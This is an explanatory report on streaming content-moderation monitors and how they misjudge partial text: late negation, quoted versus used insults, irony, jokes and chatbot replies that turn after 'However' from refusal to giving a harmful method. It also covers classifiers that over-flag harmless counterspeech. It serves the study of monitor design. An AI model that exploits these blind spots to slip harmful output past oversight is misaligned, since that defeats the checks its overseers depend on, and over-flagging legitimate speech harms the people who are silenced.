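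Suppose 100 texts begin "Our neighbour steals from", and 95 go on to name a victim while five continue with "nobody" or "none". The ideal prefix score is 0.95, and the best guess is wrong for those five texts, so these errors are part of the error floor. But nearly every text that begins "Our neighbour never steals from" will end harmlessly, so a monitor that raises the alarm at that point has made an avoidable mistake.

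An early negation usually settles whether an act happened, but later words can change the negation's scope. "Tom didn't shout at her because she was late" may mean that he didn't shout. If the next sentence is "He shouted because she had lost his keys", he did shout, and the negation applied only to the reason.

### What readers do with an early "not"

People don't always take a negation into account as soon as they read it. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people simple statements piece by piece, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and had them press a button for true or false. They recorded the N400, the brain response to a word that doesn't fit. It was larger when the last word made a sentence without a negation false, or a sentence with "is not" true.

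The N400 therefore depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, and "not" did not affect it. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first understand the statement without the negation and then negate it.

Experiments with pictures suggest the same thing. People read a sentence such as "The door is not open" and then named a pictured object as fast as they could. After sentences without a negation, they were faster when the picture matched the actual situation and appeared 750 milliseconds after the sentence. After negative sentences, a matching picture helped only when the delay was 1,500 milliseconds. In a related experiment, people who had read "There was no eagle in the sky" responded faster to a picture of an eagle as it would look in the sky. Readers seem to imagine the denied situation first and switch to the real one about a second later.

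But people normally deny things that somebody might have believed, so hardly anyone would say "A sparrow is not a vehicle". Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the delay came from the oddness of the sentences rather than from negation itself. They wrote 320 sets of sentences, had 30 students rate how natural they were, and kept the 120 sets with the most natural true negations and the 120 with the least natural.

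One study compared brain responses to natural and unnatural negative sentences. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" was natural, while "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" was unnatural because it is true but pointless to say. 28 students read the sentences word by word without having to judge them, and the researchers analysed the recordings of 24. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400, a brain response to words, than true ones, and the difference was about the same with and without a negation. In the unnatural negative sentences, true words produced about as large a response as false ones. Readers had evidently taken "isn't" into account by the time they reached "dangerous", but only when there was some reason to use the negation.

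Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that their word pairs were less strongly associated than "robin" and "bird", and that they couldn't rule out a two-stage process in some circumstances. In a later experiment, *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words, and a sentence such as "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess. The negation again didn't affect the N400, so being informative is apparently not enough for it to do so. Perhaps readers also need a context that lets them anticipate what the speaker will deny.

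All these experiments put the negation before the critical word, so they measure how quickly people use what they have already read, not how they cope when later words reverse the meaning. A one-second delay hardly matters to a moderator who reads the whole post. A classifier doesn't have this delay, but it may give "not" too little weight and never correct the mistake.

### When the whole sentence isn't enough

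Readers can misunderstand a sentence with several negations even when they can see the whole sentence and take as long as they like. Peter Wason and Shuli Reich described the best-known example in 1979, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". It means that we should ignore every head injury, however trivial, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban every missile, however small. Most people take the head injury sentence to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, and fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted it correctly.

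The sentence contains three negative elements, "no", "too trivial" and "ignored". One popular explanation is that readers lose count of them and settle for the meaning that makes sense. Readers don't seem to notice that they have done this. Eye-tracking studies found no slowdown at the point where the literal reading stops being plausible, and many people stick to their interpretation even after somebody explains the grammar.

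A forum post that reads "No neighbour is too harmless to be left alone" literally recommends leaving every neighbour alone. Most readers would probably take it as a vague threat, and the writer probably meant one. A classifier that parsed the grammar perfectly would pass the post, but a competent judge might well call it harmful. Reading such a sentence to the end doesn't remove the uncertainty, and it is better to predict how people will understand it than to predict its literal meaning.

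### Languages that put "not" at the end

English usually puts "not" before the main verb, which makes early prediction easier than in many other languages. The table shows how four languages arrange "Our neighbour did not steal the bicycle".

| Language | Order of the parts |
|---|---|
| English | our neighbour, did not, steal, the bicycle |
| German | our neighbour, stole, the bicycle, not |
| Turkish | our neighbour, the bicycle, steal-not-past |
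| Japanese | neighbour, bicycle, steal-not-past |

The German sentence is the worst for a monitor because it reads as a complete accusation until the last word. Programs that translate speech while the speaker is still talking face the same problem. *Hidden Markov Transformer for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2023) includes a German sentence that ends "und das passierte einfach nicht", or "and that simply didn't happen". In English, "didn't" comes before "happen", so the program has to wait for "nicht" or guess.

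Turkish and Japanese put the verb last and build the negation into it, so the accusation comes late as well as the denial. After "our neighbour, the bicycle", the verb could still be "repaired". If the sentence denies a theft, the negation follows "steal" within the same word, so a monitor that scores pieces of words only has to wait for the end of that word.

Longer sentences are harder to judge early because the negation can come well after the claim it denies. In "I don't think our neighbour stole the bicycle", the English negation comes near the start, but the Japanese order is "neighbour, bicycle, stole, that, think-not", which puts the whole accusation before the denial. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 is badly prepared for this because, in languages other than English, it was trained to flag harmful replies from the first token.

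Interpreters who translate from Japanese into English have to guess how a sentence will end, because the verb comes early in English. To test how well people can do this, Grissom, Orita and Boyd-Graber (2016), in *Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs*, took 200 sentences from Japanese Wikipedia articles, removed the final verb phrase from each and offered four to choose from. They recruited 56 people online and kept the 36 who passed a test of their Japanese.

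People chose correctly 81.1% of the time when they could see everything but the verb phrase, and 54.2% of the time when the researchers cut the sentences off at random points. Guessing gives 25%, so people achieved about 75% of the possible improvement over guessing in the first case and 39% in the second. In one sentence with 90% of the text showing, everybody picked the same wrong verb because it completed the sentence as naturally as the correct one.

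Even 81% is probably too high for negation. Grissom and colleagues chose wrong answers that differed clearly in meaning from the right one, so people mostly had to choose between unrelated actions. Telling "stole" from "did not steal" is harder, because the same words about the neighbour and the bicycle can come before both.

Li, Grissom and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *An Attentive Recurrent Model for Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs*, trained a neural network on beginnings that ranged from 30% to 100% of the text before the verb. It became more accurate as it received more text, and it outperformed the earlier method, especially early in the sentence. For Japanese, however, they reduced each verb to its dictionary form, which removes the endings that mark tense and negation. The network's prediction of "steal" could therefore be scored as correct even when the sentence meant that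 nobody had stolen anything. They also found that verbs are easier to predict after the Japanese word for "that", since few verbs other than "say", "think" and the like can follow it. A monitor could treat this word as a warning that the accusation may be somebody else's or may be about to be denied, although the word alone doesn't show which.

### Classifiers that had already seen the "not"

Moderation classifiers long failed to handle negation even when they had the whole text and the negation usually came early. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for programs that detect hate speech, including 273 about negation. The negation makes the statement hateful in 140 of these, for instance by denying that some group's lives matter, and harmless in the other 133, as in "We shouldn't let [group] suffer". The researchers tested two classifiers built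 on BERT, an early language model from Google, and two commercial products.

| Classifier | Flagged when the negation made it hateful | Flagged when the negation made it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First BERT classifier | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| Second BERT classifier | 60.7% | 88.0% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 3.8% |

None of the four classifiers flagged hateful statements containing a negation noticeably more often than harmless statements that negate hate. SiftNinja got 96.2% of the harmless statements right, but only because it flagged almost nothing. A high score on the harmless statements is therefore little evidence that a classifier handles negation unless it also catches the hateful ones.

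Newer, general language models did better on the same tests in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025). Llama 3 wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless negated statements and Flan-T5 22%, compared with 87 to 96% for three of the four older classifiers. Those are still high rates of false alarms for sentences of about nine words. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends both kinds of negation test, again using complete statements, to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, so developers can now check whether the improvement holds beyond English.

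Language models didn't get better at handling negation just by getting larger. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of the time were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, did best in its family. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only training models to follow instructions reduced the problem.

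### Do current language models understand "should not"?

Many monitors are language models or adapted from one, so weaknesses in those models can affect monitoring. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23 models on 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether somebody should rob a store to pay for medical care. In one version the model had to agree or disagree that the person should do it, and in another that the person should not. Each model answered each question 30 times. If a model with a settled view disagrees with one version, it should agree with the other, so its disagreement rates for the two versions should add up to 100%.

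| Models | Disagreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open American models | 71% | 80% | 151% |
| American commercial models | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| Chinese commercial models | 69% | 27% | 96% |

Elkins and Chun conclude that the small models attend to "rob the store" and ignore "not". Their figures fit that explanation, but would look much the same if the small models simply tended to answer "disagree". The commercial models clearly respond to the negation, though an average can hide inconsistent answers to particular dilemmas. These models also differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash never changed its position across all the wordings tested, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. Reasoning first helped Grok 4.1 a good deal and other models less.

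Two studies of the internal workings of language models suggest that the models detect negation but don't always give it enough weight. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were nearly perfect on plain prompts and much worse on negated ones. The negation consistently shifted their probabilities in the right direction, but often by too little to change the answer.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, two recent commercial models. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident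 in it.

The researchers traced part of the cause in a Gemma model. After "not", one component that helps retrieve the answer attended less to the words that point to it, such as "Spain". This attention fell from 36% to 9% when the model went on to give a different answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. Training the model to make stronger corrections to confident answers raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 85% on kinds of questions that it hadn't been trained on.

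"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The question is more like the sentence about bulletproof vests than the one about scuba-diving, so the failure rate may be lower for denials that people have a reason to make. But if moderation works in a similar way, the harmful phrases that a classifier recognises most confidently would be the hardest to cancel with a "not". "Tom is not a thief and a liar" would then cause more false alarms than "Tom is not always punctual", though nobody seems to have tested this.

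### A test by prefix length

No published study appears to have measured how often classifiers misjudge negation at each prefix length. The hate-speech tests score complete statements, the verb-prediction studies leave negation out, and the experiments on language models concern answers to complete questions. Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single word or phrase, could fill the gap. One set might look like this:

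- Our neighbour always steals from his customers.
- Our neighbour never steals from his customers.
- Our neighbour steals from all of his customers.
- Our neighbour steals from none of his customers.

The monitor would score each sentence after every word, along with a parallel set that replaces "steals from" with "is honest with". In the first pair, the scores should differ by the time the monitor reaches "steals", because "always" or "never" has already appeared. If they don't, the monitor isn't using the earlier word. In the second pair, the sentences are identical up to "from", so their scores must be identical up to that point. The useful measurements for this pair are how far the score falls after "none" and whether the monitor has already stopped the text by then.

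Suppose a monitor that can't reverse its verdict stops 30 of 100 sentences containing "never" and 85 of 100 containing "none". If 80 of those 85 stops came before the word "none", understanding negation better could have prevented at most the other five. To avoid the 80, the monitor would have to wait for "none" before deciding. In all 30 stops on "never", the monitor failed to use the negation, and training could reduce these errors without delaying the verdict.

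Researchers could also put more words between the verb and the negation, as in "steals from, as far as anyone on our street can tell, nobody", and count the false stops at each distance. They would also need to test denials in ordinary contexts, such as a reply to someone who has just accused the neighbour, because readers handle a denial better when there is a reason for it.

A test set with equal numbers of sentences with and without a late negation would make late negation look far more common than it is. Before counting a high score at "steals from" as an error, the researchers should sample rollouts from the chatbot or collect real posts, and measure how often "nobody" follows those words. If it rarely does, the high score is correct. German, Turkish and Japanese versions would need their own counts, because a late negation that sounds contrived in English may be the normal way to deny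 something in those languages.

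## Can an early classifier tell quoting harmful words from using them?

An early classifier can tell whether harmful words are being quoted or used only if the text has already marked them as someone else's, and English writers often do this after the quotation. Many classifiers also fail to make this distinction when they have the complete text.

Philosophers call this the difference between *use and mention*. "Tom is a fool" uses the word "fool" to insult Tom, while "'Fool' has four letters" only mentions the word. Quoting is also a kind of mention, as in "Ben called Tom a fool", which is a claim about Ben.

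Direct speech repeats somebody's words, usually in quotation marks, as in 'Ben said, "Tom is a fool."' Indirect speech fits them into the writer's own sentence, as in 'Ben said that Tom was a fool.' Indirect speech can leave it unclear whose words they are. In 'Ben said that fool Tom was late again', the insult probably comes from the writer, and Ben may have said only "Tom's late".

### Before, inside or after

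The *attribution* is the wording that identifies the speaker. In direct speech, a clause such as "said Ben" is loosely attached to the rest of the sentence, so a writer can put it almost anywhere. Journalists often put the striking words first and name the source afterwards. Indirect speech is less flexible because "Ben said that" has to come before the reported words, although "according to Ben" can follow them.

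| Version | What the text has shown by "fool" | When the speaker is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Ben said, "Tom is a lazy fool." | Ben is speaking | Before the insult |
| "Tom," said Ben, "is a lazy fool." | Ben is speaking | Before the insult |
| "Tom is a lazy fool," said Ben. | Somebody may be speaking | Two words after the insult |
| Tom is a lazy fool, according to Ben. | Nothing | Three words after the insult |
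| Tom is a lazy fool. That's what Ben says. | Nothing | In the next sentence |

Knowing who is speaking doesn't show whether the writer agrees with them. Any of these versions could continue "and Ben is right", which endorses the insult, or "which was unfair", which rejects it. If a policy allows plain reports of what people say, a monitor can allow the first two versions to continue after "fool", but it has to keep checking the text that follows.

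In the last two versions, stopping at "fool" is correct only if no attribution follows. Usually none does, because people use words much more often than they mention them. The remaining false stops are part of the error floor. An opening quotation mark should raise the monitor's threshold for stopping, but people often leave out quotation marks in informal posts.

An early classifier is more likely to have to guess in Hindi, because the verb of saying normally comes after the quoted word. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) introduces a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. In one pair, the first sentence means that somebody called a woman a certain slur, and the second means that calling a woman that slur is wrong. The two sentences are identical through the slur, so a classifier that decides at that point gives both the same label and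 gets one wrong.

Given complete sentences, the best of five simple classifiers reached 93% accuracy on the pairs that contain slurs and labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of those pairs. A large language model labelled all 416 sentences in the wider test correctly, but it had helped to write them, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat this result as an optimistic upper bound.

### Mistaking a reply for an attack

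*Counterspeech* challenges hateful or false statements and often has to repeat them to do so. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied how classifiers handle it. They used collections that pair each harmful statement with a reply opposing it. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and its statement averaged 3.44 words.

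They gave three OpenAI models two tasks. The first was to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. The second was to decide whether the text was hate speech or, in a separate test, whether it was misinformation. Several specialised classifiers did only the second task. The table shows some of the hate speech results.

| Classifier | Mention mistaken for use | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
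|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | not tested | 24.4% | 77.8% |

Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistakes about use and mention carry over into moderation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the texts in which it had misclassified a mention as a use, compared with 4.5% of those in which it had classified the mention correctly (both figures combine hate speech and misinformation). The gap is suggestive, but some texts may be hard for both tasks. The comparison between models also fits the explanation poorly, since GPT-4 misclassified mentions as uses almost three times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo but flagged less counterspeech.

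The errors depended heavily on the topic. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people, but only 0.8% of those defending migrants. In the misinformation test, the models were more likely to misjudge replies that mentioned vaccines or DNA. They were better at recognizing disagreement when a reply used blunt words such as "lies" and "fake", so they were more likely to misjudge polite corrections.

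Texts with quotation marks, the clearest sign of mention, were misclassified more often than texts without them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with only two of seven texts and six of 83, but the misinformation test showed the same pattern, with 25.0% against 9.8%. The quoted words may trigger the classifier, rather than the marks themselves, since people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially harsh.

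GPT-4 wrongly flagged much less counterspeech when the researchers gave it a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The definition and instruction without the examples achieved about half of the reduction in flagged counterspeech, and so did the examples alone. Reasoning at every token would be far too slow for a streaming monitor, but a second model could reason about the text when the first raises an alarm, much as in *FreoStream*.

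### From HateCheck to current guards

Moderators knew about this problem well before GPT-4. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate when they were designing HateCheck. Several worried about counterspeech, and one described people who quote somebody to call that person out and then get "picked up by the system".

HateCheck therefore includes 173 sentences that denounce hate while quoting it and 141 that denounce it without quoting it in full, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". The table shows how often each classifier flagged these sentences, next to its results on the plainest statements of hate.

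| Classifier | Plain hate flagged | Quoted and denounced, flagged | Denounced without full quotation, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT classifier | 88.6% | 73.4% | 70.9% |
| Second BERT classifier | 90.7% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Perspective | 98.6% | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| SiftNinja | 7.9% | 20.2% | 20.6% |

SiftNinja had the fewest false alarms, but it flagged people who denounced hate more often than people who plainly expressed it.

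Results from 2025 vary widely. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 misclassified 93.75% of the sentences that oppose hate. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation service on all of HateCheck, using only its hate categories. It caught every hateful sentence and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones. Even if all 23 were among the 314 sentences that denounce hate, the error rate on those would be 7.3%.

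That is a large improvement on the classifiers of 2020, but HateCheck's sentences are shorter and tidier than real posts, and anyone could have trained a classifier on them for years. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used four other datasets to send about five million queries to five commercial services. Their paper, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), concluded that all five, including OpenAI's, flagged too much counterspeech.

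The live chat filter on Twitch, a video streaming site, did much worse. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, for example to teach people about the phrase. The filter blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It caught only 22% of the hateful messages in the main tests. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it blocked all of them, so it seems to react mainly to particular words.

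There is much less evidence about news reports and victims' accounts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for requests whose training data pair each kind of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, including requests from journalism and victim support. Its smaller version had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on seven standard tests, but those tests mix many kinds of request, so the rate may be different for journalism and victim support. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that general-purpose language models flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. One of these was a statement somebody had made about themselves, and the models could easily flag a victim's account such as "He told me every day that I was useless" too. Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

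### What quotation marks cannot undo

Quotation can show that a writer doesn't endorse an insult, but some text is harmful even when quoted. If a post reveals Tom's private phone number, adding "Ben wrote" still leaves the number exposed. A working break-in method is just as usable inside quotation marks. A threat can also reach its target through a quotation, since "Ben says he'll let your tyres down" delivers Ben's message whether or not the writer approves.

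Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether it is acceptable even to mention certain slurs, especially when a milder form is available. Struiksma and colleagues measured an early brain response to insults that didn't detectably depend on whom the insult was about. A quoted insult plausibly sets off much the same response, but the experiment didn't compare quoted insults with direct ones.

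Readers may also lose track of the speaker. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier research on online discussions in which people struggled to tell whether somebody was mentioning a fact or stating an opinion, and such misunderstandings made the conversation more likely to turn uncivil. A late "said Ben" is even harder for readers, who must reassign to Ben an insult they have just attributed to the writer. Some may well keep blaming the writer, since people often still believe a news story's original claim after it is corrected, although the experiments on corrections tested whether people give up a false belief, not whether they remember who said something.

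### The policy decides whether attribution matters

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three rules that moderation policies often combine. One concerns offensive wording, another the author's intent, and the third usable detail. They had GPT-4.1 rate texts from 0 to 10 on several qualities and turned the ratings into verdicts. A text breaks the intent rule if

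$$h > 3, \quad a > 3 \quad \text{and} \quad a - n > 2$$

where $h$ measures how far the text concerns a harmful theme, $a$ how far it approves of or urges the act, and $n$ how far the author stays neutral, quotes or criticises. Suppose an insult scores $h = 5$, $a = 6$ and $n = 1$. It breaks the rule, because $a - n$ is 5. If an attribution raises $n$ to 7, the difference falls to −1 and the text passes, even if nothing else changes.

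The rule on usable detail does not depend on $n$, so attribution cannot change the result. A text breaks the rule if $h$ is above 3 and the text scores above 4 for either procedural steps or detail that is easy to imitate. Attribution matters only partly under the wording rule, which excuses mild quoted words but not severe or repeated ones.

Language models don't apply these distinctions reliably. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of the online comments that broke the wording rule, but its overall accuracy was only 63% because it also flagged many that didn't. Zhang and colleagues report that the four models they tested often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. The models also tended to give the same verdict under the intent and usable-detail rules when those rules required different verdicts. The "correct" verdicts came from GPT-4.1's ratings, so some of these errors may be GPT-4.1's, although people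 who checked a sample of the ratings mostly agreed with them.

Published policies differ in the same way. Nvidia's category for personal data, as *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) summarises it, covers any content that "requests, mentions, or contains" such data, so a mention is enough to break the rule. The hate policy in *UniSAFE* (2026) bars slurs but allows counterspeech, neutral reporting and accounts of incidents that clearly reject prejudice. In an account of an incident, attributing a slur to a speaker with "said Ben" may not be enough, and the monitor may have to wait to see whether the writer rejects the prejudice.

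Companies that advise advertisers are stricter still, because a brand may not want to appear next to an upsetting story, even if it is responsibly written. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) examined 895 news articles that one such company had rated unsafe, using labels such as "Hate speech", "Violence" and "Crime" more than 100 times each. An article can get such a label for reporting a crime, so attributing harmful words to their speaker is unlikely to help.

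The choice of policy also affects what counts as an error. When Willats and colleagues counted a flag in any of OpenAI's categories, false alarms on HateCheck rose from 23 to 413. Some of the extra flags were surely reasonable, since HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as harmless because it threatens an individual rather than a protected group, but a policy against threats should catch it. In the Hinglish test, the sentence reporting that somebody called a woman a slur counts as misogynistic, although a policy that permits neutral reporting would probably allow it.

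### Which errors waiting can cure

Researchers can test whether waiting would help by giving a classifier each harmless text twice, first piece by piece and then complete. If it flags the text partway through but passes the complete version, the missing words caused the error. If it flags both, waiting wouldn't fix the error.

As with a late "none", a classifier that is better at interpreting language still can't use words that haven't arrived. If a monitor stops "Tom is a lazy fool, according to Ben" at "fool", it could have avoided the false stop only by waiting for the next three words. Instructions like those Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 can reduce only the errors that remain once the attribution has appeared.

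If the post had begun "Ben said", wrongly stopping at the insult would be one of those errors. Waiting might still help, because a blunt "which is a lie" makes the writer's disagreement harder to miss. But the errors in the tests by Gligorić and colleagues and in HateCheck all occurred on finished texts, so waiting for more text could not have prevented them.

Waiting for more text also fails if the classifier ignores it. Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages to Twitch's filter, which blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35. The filter apparently judges each message separately, so naming the speaker of a quotation in the next message would not affect whether the quotation is blocked.

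Even a finished post may not show whether a slur in it is harmful, because that can depend on who is writing and for whom. Members of a group may use a slur for that group with pride, while an outsider who writes the same sentence is attacking them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on such *reclaimed* slurs, using labels from members of the communities concerned. None of the eight reliably agreed with those labels, and the researchers argue that better definitions can't give a system the judgement it lacks. Writers use these slurs rather than quote them, so there may be no attribution for a classifier to wait for.

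## What if the framing of a text changes late, or the text is fiction?

An attribution such as "said Ben" is one kind of *frame*, the information readers use to recognise a passage as, for example, a report, a joke, a warning or a story. If the frame comes late, an early verdict can be wrong in either direction. An alarming message may turn out to be a joke, and a chatbot may start by refusing a request and then help with it. Fiction is often recognisable from the start, which makes early judgement easier, but some content is harmful even in a story.

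### A threat that becomes a joke, a refusal that becomes help

The table follows two texts, a message on somebody's phone and a chatbot's reply to a user who wants to read a flatmate's private messages. The scores are hypothetical, and each is the true chance that a text with this beginning ends up harmful.

| Step | Message | Score | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I know where you live. | 0.40 | I can't help you read your flatmate's messages. | 0.03 |
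| 2 | I know when you get home. | 0.60 | It would be a breach of trust. | 0.02 |
| 3 | On Saturday I'm coming round and you can't stop me. | 0.80 | However, | 0.15 |
| 4 | I've already ordered the cake. | 0.10 | since you'll do it anyway, here is how. | 0.90 |
| 5 | Happy birthday! Love, Mum | 0 | (a working method) | 1 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 and a latched verdict stops the message at step 3. The score was correct, but one in five messages that begin this way is harmless, and this is one of them.

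Some systems might save work by clearing a text once its score is low and not reading the rest. Such a system would clear this reply at step 1, when the score was again correct. Even if the system clears replies only at very low scores, it can let through many harmful ones, because so many replies get such scores. If the score is calibrated in the strong sense, the share of cleared replies that turn out harmful is expected to equal their average score when the system cleared them. Suppose 366 of 10,000 replies are harmful, which is the base rate that Mishra and colleagues found. If the system clears 9,000 of the 10,000 at an average score of 0.03, it lets through 270 harmful replies, nearly three quarters of the total. To let through only 5% of the harmful replies, it would have to clear those 9,000 at an average score of about 0.002. Developers would need many thousands of labelled replies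 just to check that such a score was accurate.

An early all-clear also saves very little, since the monitors that Kavumba and colleagues timed need less than ten milliseconds per decision.

### Getting the joke

In a one-line joke, the last word can change the meaning of everything before it. For example, a man says he lets his accountant do his taxes because it saves time, and that last spring it saved him ten years. The word "years" turns a remark about convenience into a hint at tax fraud and prison. The implied facts are now worse, but the reader also knows that the man is joking.

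Coulson and Kutas (2001), in *Getting it*, recorded the brain responses of 28 students to jokes and to sentences with a serious ending. In one sentence, a woman who has read a lot about the dangers of smoking decides to give up "reading" in the joke and the "habit" in the serious version. Both kinds of ending were equally unexpected. When 45 other people completed the sentences, about 3% chose each ending, which gives each a surprisal of roughly 5 bits.

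The brain responses still differed. In sentences where more than 40% of people had agreed on some other ending, the jokes produced a larger N400 than the serious endings. Among the 14 students who understood the jokes best, the jokes also produced a slow negative shift over the left side of the head, from 500 to 900 milliseconds after the last word. Coulson and Kutas think this shift may reflect readers building a new interpretation. Signs of surprise appeared during the same period, so readers probably start to reinterpret before their surprise ends.

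Surprisal therefore isn't enough to detect a change of frame. A monitor that checked only for improbable words would treat "reading" and "habit" alike, although only one of them turns the sentence into a joke.

Many readers didn't get the jokes even after the last word. On true-or-false questions about the jokes, the better half of the students scored 83% and the other half 64%, though nearly everybody did well on the serious sentences. If people who missed a joke guessed, the two groups understood about 66% and 28% of the jokes. The weaker group's brain responses also differed between jokes and serious endings, which Coulson and Kutas suggest may reflect a failed search for a way to make sense of the joke. As with garden-path sentences, readers can notice that something is odd without working out what it means.

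Rare punchlines are also hard to cover in training. StreamGuard, the monitor that Kavumba and colleagues built, learns from 16 rollouts per prefix. If the language models produced each ending as often as people do, an ending with a 3% chance would appear in only 39% of these sets of 16. The training targets would still be right on average, but most of them would not reflect that ending at all.

The experiment doesn't show how well people recover from real alarm, because its jokes weren't apparent threats that turned out to be harmless. A frightened reader might work harder to find the innocent meaning, or might stop reading at step 3.

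### Friendly insults and hostile compliments

Irony can cause both kinds of error. *Ironic praise* can lead to a false stop because a friendly speaker is using unkind words. A miss is more likely with *ironic criticism*, where the words are kind but the speaker isn't.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues tracked the eyes of Chinese students as they read short stories (*Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony*, 2026). In one story, a thrifty person spends a lot of money on a handbag for a friend's birthday, and the friend says either "You are really generous!" or "You are really stingy!" In another, two people miss their train, and one says they are either really unlucky or really lucky today. The table gives the average total time 30 students spent reading the remark.

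| | Literal | Ironic |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 957 ms | 962 ms |
| Praise | 980 ms | 1,196 ms |

Readers took about a fifth of a second longer to read ironic praise than the other remarks and spent more time rereading the story before it, but irony in general didn't slow them down. They correctly answered about nine in ten questions about the speaker's meaning, whether or not the remark was ironic.

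The evidence for this pattern is modest. In a Bayesian analysis, the data favoured a special difficulty with ironic praise by only about 2.4 to 1. The reading times also come only from trials on which people answered correctly, so they exclude failures of interpretation.

Other experiments disagree about how soon irony becomes difficult. In *The roles of social status information in irony comprehension*, Wu and Wang (2022) studied 36 Mandarin speakers and found that ironic remarks took more effort than literal ones from early on, especially when the irony was aimed at a superior. Familiarity may explain part of the disagreement, because "we are really lucky today" is a stock complaint. In *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension*, Țurcan and Filik (2016) found an early difficulty with unfamiliar sarcastic remarks but not with familiar ones, although both took longer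 on later measures.

The extra work of reading irony sometimes shows up only when readers look back at the text. According to *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism*, children didn't read ironic remarks more slowly the first time through, but they spent longer looking back before they moved on. *Distinguishing Neurocognitive Processes Reflected by P600 Effects* reports a brain response to irony at about 250 milliseconds and a later P600, with no N400 between them. People may also need different amounts of time to reach the same interpretation. *Irony Processing in Adults with ADHD* (Kyriacou, Rummelhoff and Köder, 2025) compared 52 adults with ADHD and 55 without. Both groups understood irony equally well, but those with ADHD took longer to read it.

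In Zou and colleagues' stories, the reader learns about the handbag before the friend speaks. A chat message can reverse the order, as in "You are really stingy! I only gave you socks." A reader or monitor that has only reached "stingy" has no reason to expect praise. Familiarity with irony doesn't solve this, but earlier messages in the conversation might, if the monitor receives them.

### After "However"

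Chatbot replies can also change direction, often with a word such as "However". Li and colleagues found that their Streaming Content Monitor focuses mainly on nouns and verbs at the point where it stops a reply, while conjunctions and similar words are more prominent before that point. In one of their examples, a reply explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and offers a guide to those who are "determined to pursue this criminal activity". They conclude that the monitor successfully focuses on such turning points.

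The monitor stops a reply after flagging four words as harmful. In this example, it would stop the reply before the guide appeared if it flagged "determined", "pursue", "criminal" and "activity". That would be an ideal time to stop, since nothing irreversible would have happened yet.

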